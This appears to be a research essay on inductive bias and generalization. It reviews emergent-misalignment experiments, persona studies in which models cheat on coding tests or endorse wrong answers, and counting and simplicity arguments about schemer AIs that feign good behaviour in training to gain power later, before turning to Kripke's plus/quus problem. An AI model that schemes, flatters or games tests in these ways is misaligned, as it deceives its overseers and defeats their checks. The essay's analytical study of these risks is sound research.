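Φ⁻¹(unsafe rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(unsafe rate on the training topic)

Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it better. For spread from medical advice to home repairs, the line explained 97% of the variation.

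A forecaster can apply such a line to a model that was not used to fit it. Mukherjee and colleagues left out each model in turn and predicted its results from the other four. The predictions explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for *sycophancy* (excessive flattery and agreement). There were exceptions, such as one model whose slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

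The line does not explain why models learn the broad lesson rather than the narrow one. One possible reason is that making a model harmful everywhere takes a simpler change than making it harmful on one topic. If so, restricting training to simpler changes should make the harmful behaviour spread more for the same unsafe rate on the training topic. Two common techniques do this. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the kinds of change training can make. In the model where the researchers compared them most closely, neither technique changed the line's slope by more than 0.13. This is some evidence against the explanation, though the preference for simple changes may already have been so strong that strengthening it made no difference.

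The choice of layers to train mattered more. From medical advice to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. The table shows the effect of this difference if α were −1 in both cases, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Unsafe answers on the training topic | On a new topic, first three layers trained | On a new topic, last three layers trained |
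|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 90% | 42% | 30% |
| 98% | 62% | 41% |

Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers training changed, with similar rates on new topics and on the training topic.

### Is the broad lesson simpler?

If the narrow lesson were as easy to learn as the broad one, small changes to training should sometimes produce it. Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases by training a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate, which can push a model from one solution to another. They wanted a run that fitted the financial advice at least as well as another run but behaved better elsewhere. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they sampled more answers, and they found no meaningfully different solution. They used one model and one training set for this search, so a narrow solution that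 these schedules could not reach may still exist.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions more directly, using measures of efficiency and stability, and found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a related finding, that the general solution consistently achieves lower loss on the narrow task. If that holds widely, the broad lesson fits the training slightly better than the narrow one, as well as being easier to learn.

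These comparisons come closest to measuring the simplicity of the two lessons. In most other work on emergent misalignment, simplicity is only a proposed explanation, and there are others. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on people's online answers to chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. The upvoted answers contain no obvious harmful lesson for a model to learn. Fine-tuning on any data may erase part of a model's earlier safety training, and a forecaster who ignores this will overestimate how much of the misalignment comes from a broad lesson.

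The model's state before fine-tuning also matters. Using its internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning, the researchers could predict 20–50% of the variation in how well it would answer those questions afterwards. *Generalization Dynamics* took copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. The paper conjectures that the representations that let a model generalize from its training can suddenly break and later recover. If so, the simplicity of "be a harmful assistant" may not be fixed, even for one model.

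### The default character

Developers often fine-tune a model with a *system prompt*, an instruction placed before every conversation, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Both "do this under that prompt" and "do this always" then fit the training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which one models learn, and they suggest that a model has a default character that influences all the others it can play. Training under a prompt that brings out a character close to the default changes the default too, so the behaviour also appears under other prompts. Training under a prompt that brings out a less similar character mostly changes that character alone.

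To test this, they made 120 fine-tuned models by training two models on each of four behaviours under each of 15 prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, endorsing users' wrong solutions and cheating on coding tests. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's average internal activity compared with no special prompt. The larger the change, the more the behaviour stayed limited to its prompt after fine-tuning, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

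Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance deliberately. Before teaching a behaviour under a "playful" prompt, they trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under that prompt as it would by default. In other runs, they trained it to respond as it would under another prompt, such as one for an amnesiac character. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the behaviour appeared under the playful prompt than under other prompts.

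| Earlier training of the playful prompt | Distance from default | Goblins | Endorsing wrong solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Matched to the amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Matched to the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |

Bringing the playful character closer to the default made all three behaviours spread more. This is better evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the distance themselves. However, they measured only the distance between characters. Changing one shared character may be simpler than making an exception for one prompt, but they didn't measure simplicity.

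A model can also learn the narrow lesson if training favours it. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for departing from a reference character. In reinforcement learning, this reduced cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model still became more accurate. Like inoculation prompting, the penalty changes what the model learns from the same examples.

### Counting the goals that would pass training

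The goals of a model that plans far ahead and knows it is in training are harder to forecast. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a *schemer* as an AI that does well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. For example, it might want to make as many paperclips as possible and expect developers to change that goal if it acted on it. As long as it gives the answers they want, its goal fits the training as well as the intended one does.

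Carlsmith sets out a counting argument for expecting schemers, which Evan Hubinger and others have also made:

1. A model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as the intended goal or a close proxy.
2. A schemer can have almost any ambitious long-term goal, because doing well in training would serve all of them.
3. So there are many more ways to be a schemer that does well than to be anything else that does well.
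4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step. Someone who lives near ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant may still eat Mexican food every night because they prefer it, and training may also favor one type of model. Even if there were 2^100 schemers' goals for every goal of another kind, a process that halved the possibilities at each step would need only 100 steps to overcome the difference, and a large training run can have more than a million. Carlsmith therefore relies on a vaguer version of the argument. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so unless we have a good reason to think that training avoids them, we should take the possibility seriously. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained with ordinary methods.

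Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. They argue that the counting argument for scheming would also prove that neural networks never learn to add. In one experiment, a network learned to add after training on 992 problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. They include many versions of quus, which match addition on the training examples but start to differ from it just outside them.

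Training can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, and their parameters were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting fails because it treats every possibility as equally likely without good reason.

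### Counting parameter settings

Readers who commented on the essay objected that its argument relies on counting the wrong things. Training searches through settings of a network's parameters, and many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, as Valle Pérez and colleagues found in small networks. If we count settings, more may well produce addition than all versions of quus combined, so a counting argument can lead us to predict that networks generalise.

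One commenter on the essay adds that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. Suppose a network stores its goal in 20 bits. A goal that needs only 8 bits leaves 12 free, which have 2^12 = 4,096 possible settings. A goal that needs 15 bits leaves 5 free, which have 32. The simpler goal therefore has 128 times as many settings.

This answers the objection from the addition example, but it also makes the counting argument much weaker. The argument now depends on what share of the parameter settings that do well belong to schemers, rather than on how many goals a schemer could have. Nobody can estimate that share for a language model.

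Counting possibilities without knowing how training samples from them also leads to contradictions. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Three methods that each treat every possibility as equally likely give different answers. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle.

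A reader objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any space of goals. The author replied that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but evolution easily produces legs. This seems like a sound reply to anyone who is certain of doom, but it gives no reason for confidence in a good outcome, since we don't know whether training favours friendly goals as strongly as evolution favours legs.

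CoinRun provides some evidence for Belrose and Pope's view. A few randomly placed coins in training were enough to make Langosco and colleagues' agents better at getting the coin in new levels, even though astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the training levels. But any of those rules could lose reward in a level slightly different from the training levels, whereas a schemer would notice the new level and do what the designers want. CoinRun agents can't adapt in this way, so the result is little evidence about models that can.

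Repeating the CoinRun experiment with more capable models would test the counting argument better. If models that plan ahead and understand their training kept arriving at the intended goal from different random seeds, the argument's last step would look wrong. But researchers couldn't tell which goal the models had from scores and ordinary conversations, because a schemer would look good on those too. They would need a reliable way to read goals from a network's internal workings.

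### How much simpler is a schemer's goal?

Hubinger also argues from simplicity. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger assumes that schemers and other models have the same knowledge and planning ability and differ only in their goals. Training can give a schemer the simplest possible long-term goal, whereas other models need a goal as complicated as "follow instructions helpfully, honestly and harmlessly". If training favours simple models, it therefore favours schemers.

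Carlsmith accepts that a schemer's goal can probably be simpler, and asks how many parameters this would save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. A schemer can't save these by leaving out honesty, because it needs to understand honesty to give the answers that developers reward. It saves only on the parameters that turn a concept into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

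Whether Carlsmith's fraction is negligible depends on how simplicity influences training. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 parameters in a trillion hardly matter. If training instead halves a solution's probability for each extra bit, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is about 10^15 times as likely.

The forecast also depends on how much scheming hurts performance. In the free energy formula, 50 parameters that need precise values add up to 25 to a solution's LLC. After a million examples, an average loss only 0.00035 lower per example would cancel the advantage of not needing them. A schemer has to work out that it should behave well and keep checking whether it is time to stop, which takes effort that other models can put into the task. Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning probably hurts a schemer more than a simpler goal helps it. The harm could be very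 small, though, if a capable model finds such reasoning easy.

Belrose and Pope reject the simplicity argument with another parody. By the same reasoning, a network trained on addition problems could memorise them and do something very simple everywhere else, such as always answering zero, so a preference for simplicity should favour memorising over learning to add. The parody isn't convincing, because the network would also need to store which problems it memorised. Identifying 992 problems out of 100 million takes thousands of bits, far more than a short program for addition. This objection doesn't apply to schemers if they can recognise training from general knowledge, because they then don't need a list of training examples.

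Their other points are stronger. They argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to behave very differently when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also doubt that a network would store its goal in a separate part that training could fill with any goal, because they think a goal is a way of describing patterns in behaviour. If they are right, Hubinger's sum of the complexity of knowledge, planning and goal leaves out the complexity of making those parts work together.

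The simplicity argument leads to a testable prediction. Carlsmith points out that if training strongly favours simple goals and any long-term goal will do, a schemer should end up with the simplest one, even if it had nothing to do with training. His deliberately silly example is a model trained to collect gold coins that ends up wanting to maximise hydrogen. If misaligned models instead turn out to have goals related to their training, such as wanting approval, proponents of the argument will need to explain why those goals were simpler. Emergent misalignment fits this second possibility better, since training on bad advice led to harmful answers elsewhere rather than to an unrelated goal.

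### Aiming at what people want

Carlsmith's point about honesty also supports a hopeful forecast. To predict what people write, a language model has to understand what they want, so it may need little extra to pursue what they want. Belrose considers the case for optimism obvious, because developers try hard to align these models and because nearly all the training data comes from people and is "dripping with human values and concepts".

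Pretraining data also describes flatterers, villains and con artists, and a model that can represent them may need as little further training to imitate them as to adopt the intended goal. Emergent misalignment shows that training on a modest amount of bad advice can be enough. Pretraining makes the intended goal simpler to specify, but it does the same for many rival goals, and forecasters need to know how much it simplifies each.

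The hopeful view would gain support if good behaviour spread as easily as bad. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, reports that training a model on narrow examples of good behaviour may make it behave well more broadly, a kind of "emergent alignment". Explaining the behaviour may also help, since *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) finds that training a model on the reason for a behaviour improves how the behaviour generalises. This may be because a reason is consistent with fewer lessons than the behaviour alone.

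A model that clearly understands what people want but aims at something slightly different would be evidence against the hopeful view. Evans's research may have found a mild case. When users asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Claude gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic, which makes Claude, but not if they named Google or OpenAI instead. Claude presumably knew that people want an unbiased estimate.

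### When the intended goal fits best

A scheming model can have exactly the same training loss as a model with the intended goal, but simplicity can also favour a wrong goal whose loss is slightly higher. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine developers who describe the behaviour they want in a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, so thoroughly that only the intended behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss. These rules will probably still allow shortcuts that ignore some exceptions and fine distinctions but get most cases right. A shortcut has a slightly higher loss but may be much simpler. If so, under the free energy formula, the idealised learner prefers it until there is enough data for the difference in loss to outweigh the difference in simplicity.

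The mathematics is sound under its assumptions, so the argument depends on whether real training behaves like the idealised learner and whether the aligned solution is the more complex one. On the first point, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on small transformers. Training first approached a solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to one with a higher LLC, as the theory would suggest. But in those experiments the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised its training tasks, so a preference for simplicity would have been desirable.

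The second point is harder to judge because human values look complicated when written out as rules, but a pretrained model may already represent most of the distinctions. The goal "do what these people would approve of on reflection" could then be simpler than a shortcut that gets only the common cases right. The argument is most worrying for exceptions that are both rare in training and hard to infer from anything else the model knows, since ignoring them barely increases the training loss.

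Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that developers often compress models to run them on phones or robots, giving up some accuracy to make them simpler. If the intended values are the more complex part of a model, compression should damage them sooner than it damages comparable shortcuts. If models kept making fine moral distinctions under heavy compression while losing skills that seemed simpler, that would be evidence against the argument.

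### Errors of fact and errors of aim

A preference for simplicity may help a model's abilities to generalise more reliably than its values. Competence is useful for almost any task, so training can teach it even when the designers have made mistakes. A badly designed coding test may reward cheating, but finding a clever cheat still takes skill. Values get no such help. If graders slightly prefer agreeable answers to honest ones, the goal that fits training best is to be agreeable, and a preference for simple solutions won't make the model honest. (This is a case of goal misspecification, since the reward itself is wrong.)

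The difference may continue after training, because failed predictions can reveal a model's factual errors but not its mistaken goals. If a model has learned a wrong rule for leap years, some of its dates will eventually fail to match the calendar. It then has a reason to find the mistake, since wrong dates can make its plans fail. If it has instead learned to seek praise a little too much, that goal doesn't make any of its predictions wrong. The model may notice the goal, but it will use the goals it already has to decide whether to change it.

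The argument is persuasive about where correction comes from, but it doesn't show that values generalise poorly. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, sycophancy spread to new topics with almost no loss. Learned values may generalise as well as skills do, whether or not they are the intended values.

An important exception is a model that wants to do what its designers meant. If it is wrong about what they meant, its error is factual, and it has a reason to ask them and correct it. Training would then need to get only that one desire right, rather than a complete set of values. But a model that wants its designers to *say* they are satisfied would ask many of the same questions.

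Researchers could test this by giving models a small flaw in their values and a small error in their knowledge, then training them on long tasks that don't directly reward correcting either one. If the argument is right, the factual error will tend to shrink, while the flaw in values will stay or drift. If both shrank reliably without anyone supervising the values, that would cast serious doubt on the argument.

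## Whether a learner's bias answers the skeptic

Suppose we train a network on sums of numbers below 57 and then ask it for 68 + 57. The training data fit quus as well as plus. But once we fix the architecture, the training procedure and the random seed, the network will give a definite answer. If it answers 125, it does so because of its inductive bias.

The best case that a learner's bias answers Kripke's skeptic starts from Kripke's reason for rejecting simplicity, which was that it can only help us choose between hypotheses we already understand. A learner's bias, however, is a fact about the learner, and it has its effect whether or not anyone has thought of plus or quus. The skeptic asked for a fact that separates the two, and a bias together with a training history seems to be one.

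It also seems to settle the case of a CoinRun agent that the researchers delete before anyone moves a coin. The agent had a *disposition* to run past coins in other places, just as a glass that nobody ever drops has a disposition to break. *Dispositionalism* is the view that such dispositions determine what someone means. A bias is a disposition to acquire other dispositions. In CoinRun, it is this kind of network's tendency to learn to run right when trained on these levels. After training, the agent's parameters determine what it will do, and the bias helps explain why they ended up that way. Kripke argued that dispositions can't make it true that someone means plus, and if he is right, a bias can't either.

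### Numbers too large to add

The woman has no disposition to add two numbers so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls such numbers inaccessible. Everything the woman is disposed to do fits infinitely many versions of quus that differ from addition only there. A network has the same problem if it can only take in inputs up to a certain length. We could in principle list its answer to every sum it can receive, and even if every answer were right, the list would fit many functions besides plus. (Lewis would let naturalness choose between them.)

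Simon Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions also go beyond what can happen. A glass has a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this example). Similarly, the woman would give the sum of two enormous numbers if her present dispositions could operate on them. Boghossian answers that the glass would still be the same kind of thing on Alpha Centauri, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to do so now.

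Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) offers a reply that doesn't assume a larger brain. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, illustrates it with a very slow adder who has to add two 15-digit numbers and will die before reaching the fourteenth column. The digits there are 1 and 3, and she is still disposed to add them and write 4. If she has the right disposition for every column, she has what Warren calls a *composite* disposition to give the whole sum. Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, disputes a similar proposal that dispositions to complete simple tasks determine what people mean.

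Guardo finds Warren's reply promising, and it seems better than Blackburn's because the woman already has all the small dispositions. The skeptic can still ask what makes them steps in one procedure, since using a procedure itself looks like following a rule. The reply also depends on how a learner adds, because a network that adds short numbers by some other method may have no small dispositions that carry over to longer ones.

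### Telling mistakes from a different rule

People also have dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to count that as wrong, but if his dispositions determine what he means, he is correctly calculating a different function.

Warren's solution is to count only some dispositions. As Guardo sets it out, a disposition to give an answer counts if it meets these conditions:

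- The situation is *normal*, so that nothing interferes with the person's general cognitive functioning.
- The disposition is *general*, so that the person gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of normal situations.
- The answer is *stable*, so that checking it again and again tends to produce the same one.

A drunk who answers 5 has therefore made a mistake, because sober checking would give 125.

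Warren admits that some errors may remain even in normal situations. In *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, Berg (2025) asks what would make them errors if dispositions in normal situations are supposed to determine what is correct. Suppose a woman can't tell elms from beeches and calls both elms. She knows they are different trees and that "elm" names only one. She is sober, the light is good, and looking again doesn't change her mind. By Warren's conditions, her word "elm" means "elm or beech", so she makes no mistake when she calls a beech an elm, which seems wrong.

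Berg also constructs a version of quus that passes the stability condition. Someone who follows it uses quus on prime-numbered attempts at a sum and plus on all the others. If the woman always answers 125, she departs from Berg's rule only on the prime-numbered attempts, which are about 17% of the first thousand and 8% of the first million. That share keeps falling towards zero, so by Warren's definition her answers are stable for Berg's rule as well as for plus.

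Guardo's own objection would apply even if Warren's conditions picked out exactly the right answers. Guardo asks why the dispositions a person has under those conditions should determine what is correct, rather than the ones she has when drunk. It would be circular to reply that they are the ones that produce correct answers. Guardo argues that this is a normal question to ask of a theory that explains one thing in terms of another. For example, neuroscientists who hold that the neocortex stores our general knowledge can point to brain scans and to patients with damage there.

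The same question comes up in practice with language models. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its answer may depend on whether the software always picks the most probable word or picks at random according to the probabilities. Someone has to decide which setting counts. Warren explains normal situations partly by the circumstances in which a creature's cognitive mechanisms developed. For a trained agent, the closest equivalent is its training distribution. But the CoinRun agent's dispositions in the original training levels fit both goals.

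### What an agent will do and what it should do

Kripke's best-known objection is that dispositions are the wrong kind of fact to constitute meaning. He writes that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." If the woman means plus, she should answer 125 whether or not she will, but her dispositions concern only what she will answer.

Boghossian doubts that meaning is normative in the strict sense. He adds that even if the concept of meaning were normative, meaning plus might still consist in having a disposition. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that an act's goodness consists in its producing happiness without thinking that "good" means "produces happiness". Boghossian prefers to argue that the woman is disposed to answer 125 partly because she means plus. If meaning plus were the same as having that disposition, the disposition would have to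 explain itself.

A learner's bias might help the dispositionalist. The CoinRun agent's training and bias explain why it is disposed to run right, so we don't have to explain the disposition by citing the disposition itself. But this explanation doesn't require a goal, and a bias explains bad answers just as well as good ones. Bias explains why the classifiers of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues relied on the less accurate feature. The classifiers' wrong answers counted as errors because the researchers had fixed the correct labels in advance.

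Kripke argues that we can't answer the skeptic by building a machine that adds and saying that "plus" means whatever the machine computes. Machines break down, and in his view a machine's physical workings alone don't determine whether a particular output is a malfunction. That depends on what the designer intended the machine to compute.

### A learner and its teacher

Suppose a teacher shows two networks the same sums of numbers below 57. When asked for 68 + 57, one network answers 125 and the other answers 5. Each has generalised according to its own bias. The teacher says only the first has understood her, because she meant plus.

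This is the best case for saying that bias only moves the problem from the network to the teacher. The first network succeeded because its bias matched the teacher's, but the skeptic can ask what made it true that the teacher meant plus. Her past sums and her dispositions are finite too. From her bias, we can learn only what she would say about 68 + 57. Saying that both she and the network prefer simple rules doesn't help unless someone has chosen a measure by which plus is simpler.

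Engineers try many designs and keep those that generalise as they hoped, which partly explains why a network's bias would match a human teacher's. Teney and colleagues suspect that engineers chose activation functions for images this way. This selection gives us reason to expect a match on familiar kinds of task, but less reason to expect one for goals that nobody has tested. Even a complete explanation of the match wouldn't show why agreeing with the teacher counts as being correct.

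No single bias can match every teacher. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which are results about the limits of learning algorithms, make this precise. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. Three days have eight possible histories. The table compares two ways of predicting.

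| What happens | Errors if you always predict T | Errors if you predict T first, then the same as yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |

Each method makes no errors in one of the eight histories, one error in three of them, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. The same is true of every other possible method, so if all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

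David Wolpert, who proved some of the original theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because it treats all histories as equally likely. That amounts to assuming that past breakfasts carry no information about the next one, and so that learning is impossible. They accept the weaker result that any algorithm that takes only data and produces a conclusion does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

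But many standard algorithms take a second input besides the data, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a *model*. It is the set of hypotheses the user wants to consider, and it expresses a bias. One such algorithm picks the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the model isn't too rich and there is enough data, this algorithm provably does almost as well as the best hypothesis in the model. Picking the hypothesis with the most errors has no such guarantee. We can therefore justify the first algorithm relative to whatever model we choose. But it can't find plus if the model includes quus and not plus, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) stresses that no model has an absolute justification.

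People can defend their choice of model by pointing to past experience, but that defence relies on further assumptions, which need their own defence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this may lead to an endless regress. They also report Samir Okasha's view that the regress is less troubling than having to defend a single assumption about the whole of nature. In practice, researchers question particular assumptions and can test some of them.

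The theorems give Kripke's skeptic only limited support. They concern whether a learner will get the right answer, and they assume that there is one. Anyone can find out whether breakfast is tasty by eating it, but the skeptic claims there is no comparable fact about what the teacher meant. The theorems show that a learner's bias has to suit its situation, which doesn't imply that the teacher meant nothing in particular.

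### Shared habits and correction

A middle view starts from how people learn to add. Children pick up addition from a limited number of examples because they tend to generalise as their teachers do, and when they don't, someone corrects them. Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, relies on this practice rather than on a fact about the individual speaker. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, we may say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with ours often enough, especially on simple sums, and his mistakes look like slips in a procedure we share. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 doesn't look like such a slip.

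This gives a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on Jones's own dispositions, which Berg thinks any account needs. But a community's dispositions are finite too, and a whole community can be wrong. On a dark night everyone might mistake a cow for a horse, and Boghossian used a case like this in 1989 to argue against community accounts. A defender could reply that the practice continues, and in the morning someone will walk up to the animal and correct the others. That seems a fair answer about the cow, but it doesn't help with inaccessible numbers, because nobody will ever be able to correct anyone about them.

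An artificial learner may lack the shared biases. A network that starts from random parameters and learns only from mazes has little in common with a child, though a pretrained language model will have picked up many human habits from text. An artificial learner may also lack the correction. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, point out that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test is only measured against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, treat a word as the expression of a social norm. They argue that an artificial system has to connect words to the world by using them with a community, and that its designers can't simply assign the meanings.

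Designers can supply more correction, for instance by moving the coin in some CoinRun levels. However, a person who is corrected can recognise their earlier answer as a mistake as well as change their behaviour. If the woman had answered 5 and a friend objected, she would probably say that she had miscalculated and that, by her own standard, she should have answered 125. When designers retrain the CoinRun agent, its parameters change and it starts to collect coins, but that process doesn't settle whether they have corrected a mistake or given the agent a new goal.

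Verheggen argues that a speaker's words have standards of correctness only if she is aware that she could be mistaken, and that this awareness comes from talking with others about a shared world. A language model may apologise and revise its answer, but the apology could be one more habit it learned in training.

### Sums longer than those in training

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument directly to language models. They fine-tuned several models on sums of numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94.4% of sums right within that range, 0.1% when the numbers were one or two digits longer, and none when they were three or four digits longer.

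The researchers then tried six ways of giving models a helpful bias, three of them on addition:

- A *column decoder* replaces the usual text output for numbers. It has access to the digits in matching columns and produces the answer from right to left.
- *Auxiliary training* adds information about each number's size and digits to the usual text, and trains the model to keep track of such features as columns and carries.
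- The *Abacus* method labels each digit with its place in the number, which helps the model line up the columns. It doesn't include any instructions for carrying.

The table shows the percentage of sums that two of the models got exactly right.

| Model and longest training numbers | Added bias | Within training lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | None | 30.2 | 0 | 0 |
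| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | None | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Auxiliary training | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Abacus | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

For the other three methods, the task was to decide whether all the numbers in a list were positive. The researchers told a much larger model to assume that the statement was true, read through the list, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. They also trained small networks from scratch on lists of up to 40 numbers. Networks trained to write out each step stayed reliable on longer lists than networks trained on the answers alone. The last method changed how the network scores the relevance of different parts of its input. According to Barman and colleagues, each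 of the six methods extended the range in which models applied the rule correctly, but none eliminated the collapse in accuracy.

When someone answers the skeptic by appealing to inductive bias, Barman and colleagues ask where the bias comes in. They note that transformers can in principle run any program, but that this doesn't give a model a general ability to follow rules or to learn new ones. That is true, but Kripke's skeptic asks about a single rule, and a network could be very good at addition without being able to follow any other. The experiments support a stronger reply. Barman and colleagues say of the Abacus labels that the bias "is doing most of the work", and each added bias took the models somewhat beyond their training without settling how they should go on after that.

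They also mistakenly present the collapse as a prediction of the plus and quus problem. Kripke's argument doesn't predict any failure. The skeptic accepts that the woman will answer 125, and would raise the same challenge about a network that got every sum right at every length anyone could test.

### A quus-like rule or a limit of performance

In a trivial sense, the collapse shows that the models had learned something like quus. The researchers always used the model's most probable output, so each model had one fixed answer to each sum, and some mathematical function matches all of those answers. The result would be more interesting if the wrong answers followed a simple pattern, such as ignoring every digit past the trained length. For these tests, Barman and colleagues report only how often the whole answer was right, so we can't tell from their results whether the wrong answers did.

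The results also don't look like occasional slips in a general procedure. If Llama-3.2-1B added column by column, with the same small chance of an error in each column, its 94.4% accuracy within its training range should have stayed above 90% for numbers one or two digits longer, but it fell to 0.1%. Warren's appeal to composite dispositions doesn't work for this model, since whatever it does with 15 columns apparently doesn't carry over to a sixteenth.

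The Abacus results suggest that the model fails partly because it has trouble keeping the columns aligned. Labelling the digits raised accuracy at the longest lengths from zero to 34.2%, even though the labels gave no help with carrying. Squared paper might similarly help a person who adds well but loses their place in long numbers. The failure looks more like a limit of performance than a rival rule, but the model still got about two thirds of those sums wrong with the labels.

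In another test, Barman and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen3-32B, a procedure for adding from right to left and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 sums of five-digit numbers right, but in only 24 of those were all the steps right too. For 55900 + 40560 it wrote 0 for every digit of the answer as it went along, and then gave the correct total, 96460. With 35-digit numbers it got 39% right, compared with 26% when asked only for the answer. The procedure helped with long numbers, but many of the model's correct answers can't have come from the steps it wrote down. (The researchers had switched off its reasoning mode, and most of the other models were small, so these tests say little about what the strongest current models can do.)

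Most plausibly, the fine-tuned models had learned ways of adding that worked only at lengths close to those in training. One could also say that they computed some other function perfectly. Both descriptions fit all the behaviour, just as several accounts of Armstrong and Mindermann's kind fit the mouse in the dark. Engineers have a good reason to speak of a limit, since they want the model to add and this description points them towards repairs such as better column labels, but it is the engineers who supply addition as the standard.

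### What each position concludes

The positions largely agree about prediction and disagree about constitution and correctness.

| Position | What will the agent do? | What makes a goal its own? | What counts as a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalist | Its bias and training data determine this | Its dispositions in suitable conditions | Departing from what the designers meant, which their own dispositions determine |
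| Kripke's skeptic | Accepts that we can forecast this | Nothing | Nothing, since no fact settles what the designers meant either |
| Community view | Shared biases help explain why teaching often works | Nothing about the agent alone; we may credit it with a goal if it agrees with us in enough cases | Whatever the community's continuing practice would correct |
| Sterkenburg and Grünwald | We can justify a prediction relative to a chosen model | Not part of their question | They take the right answers as given |

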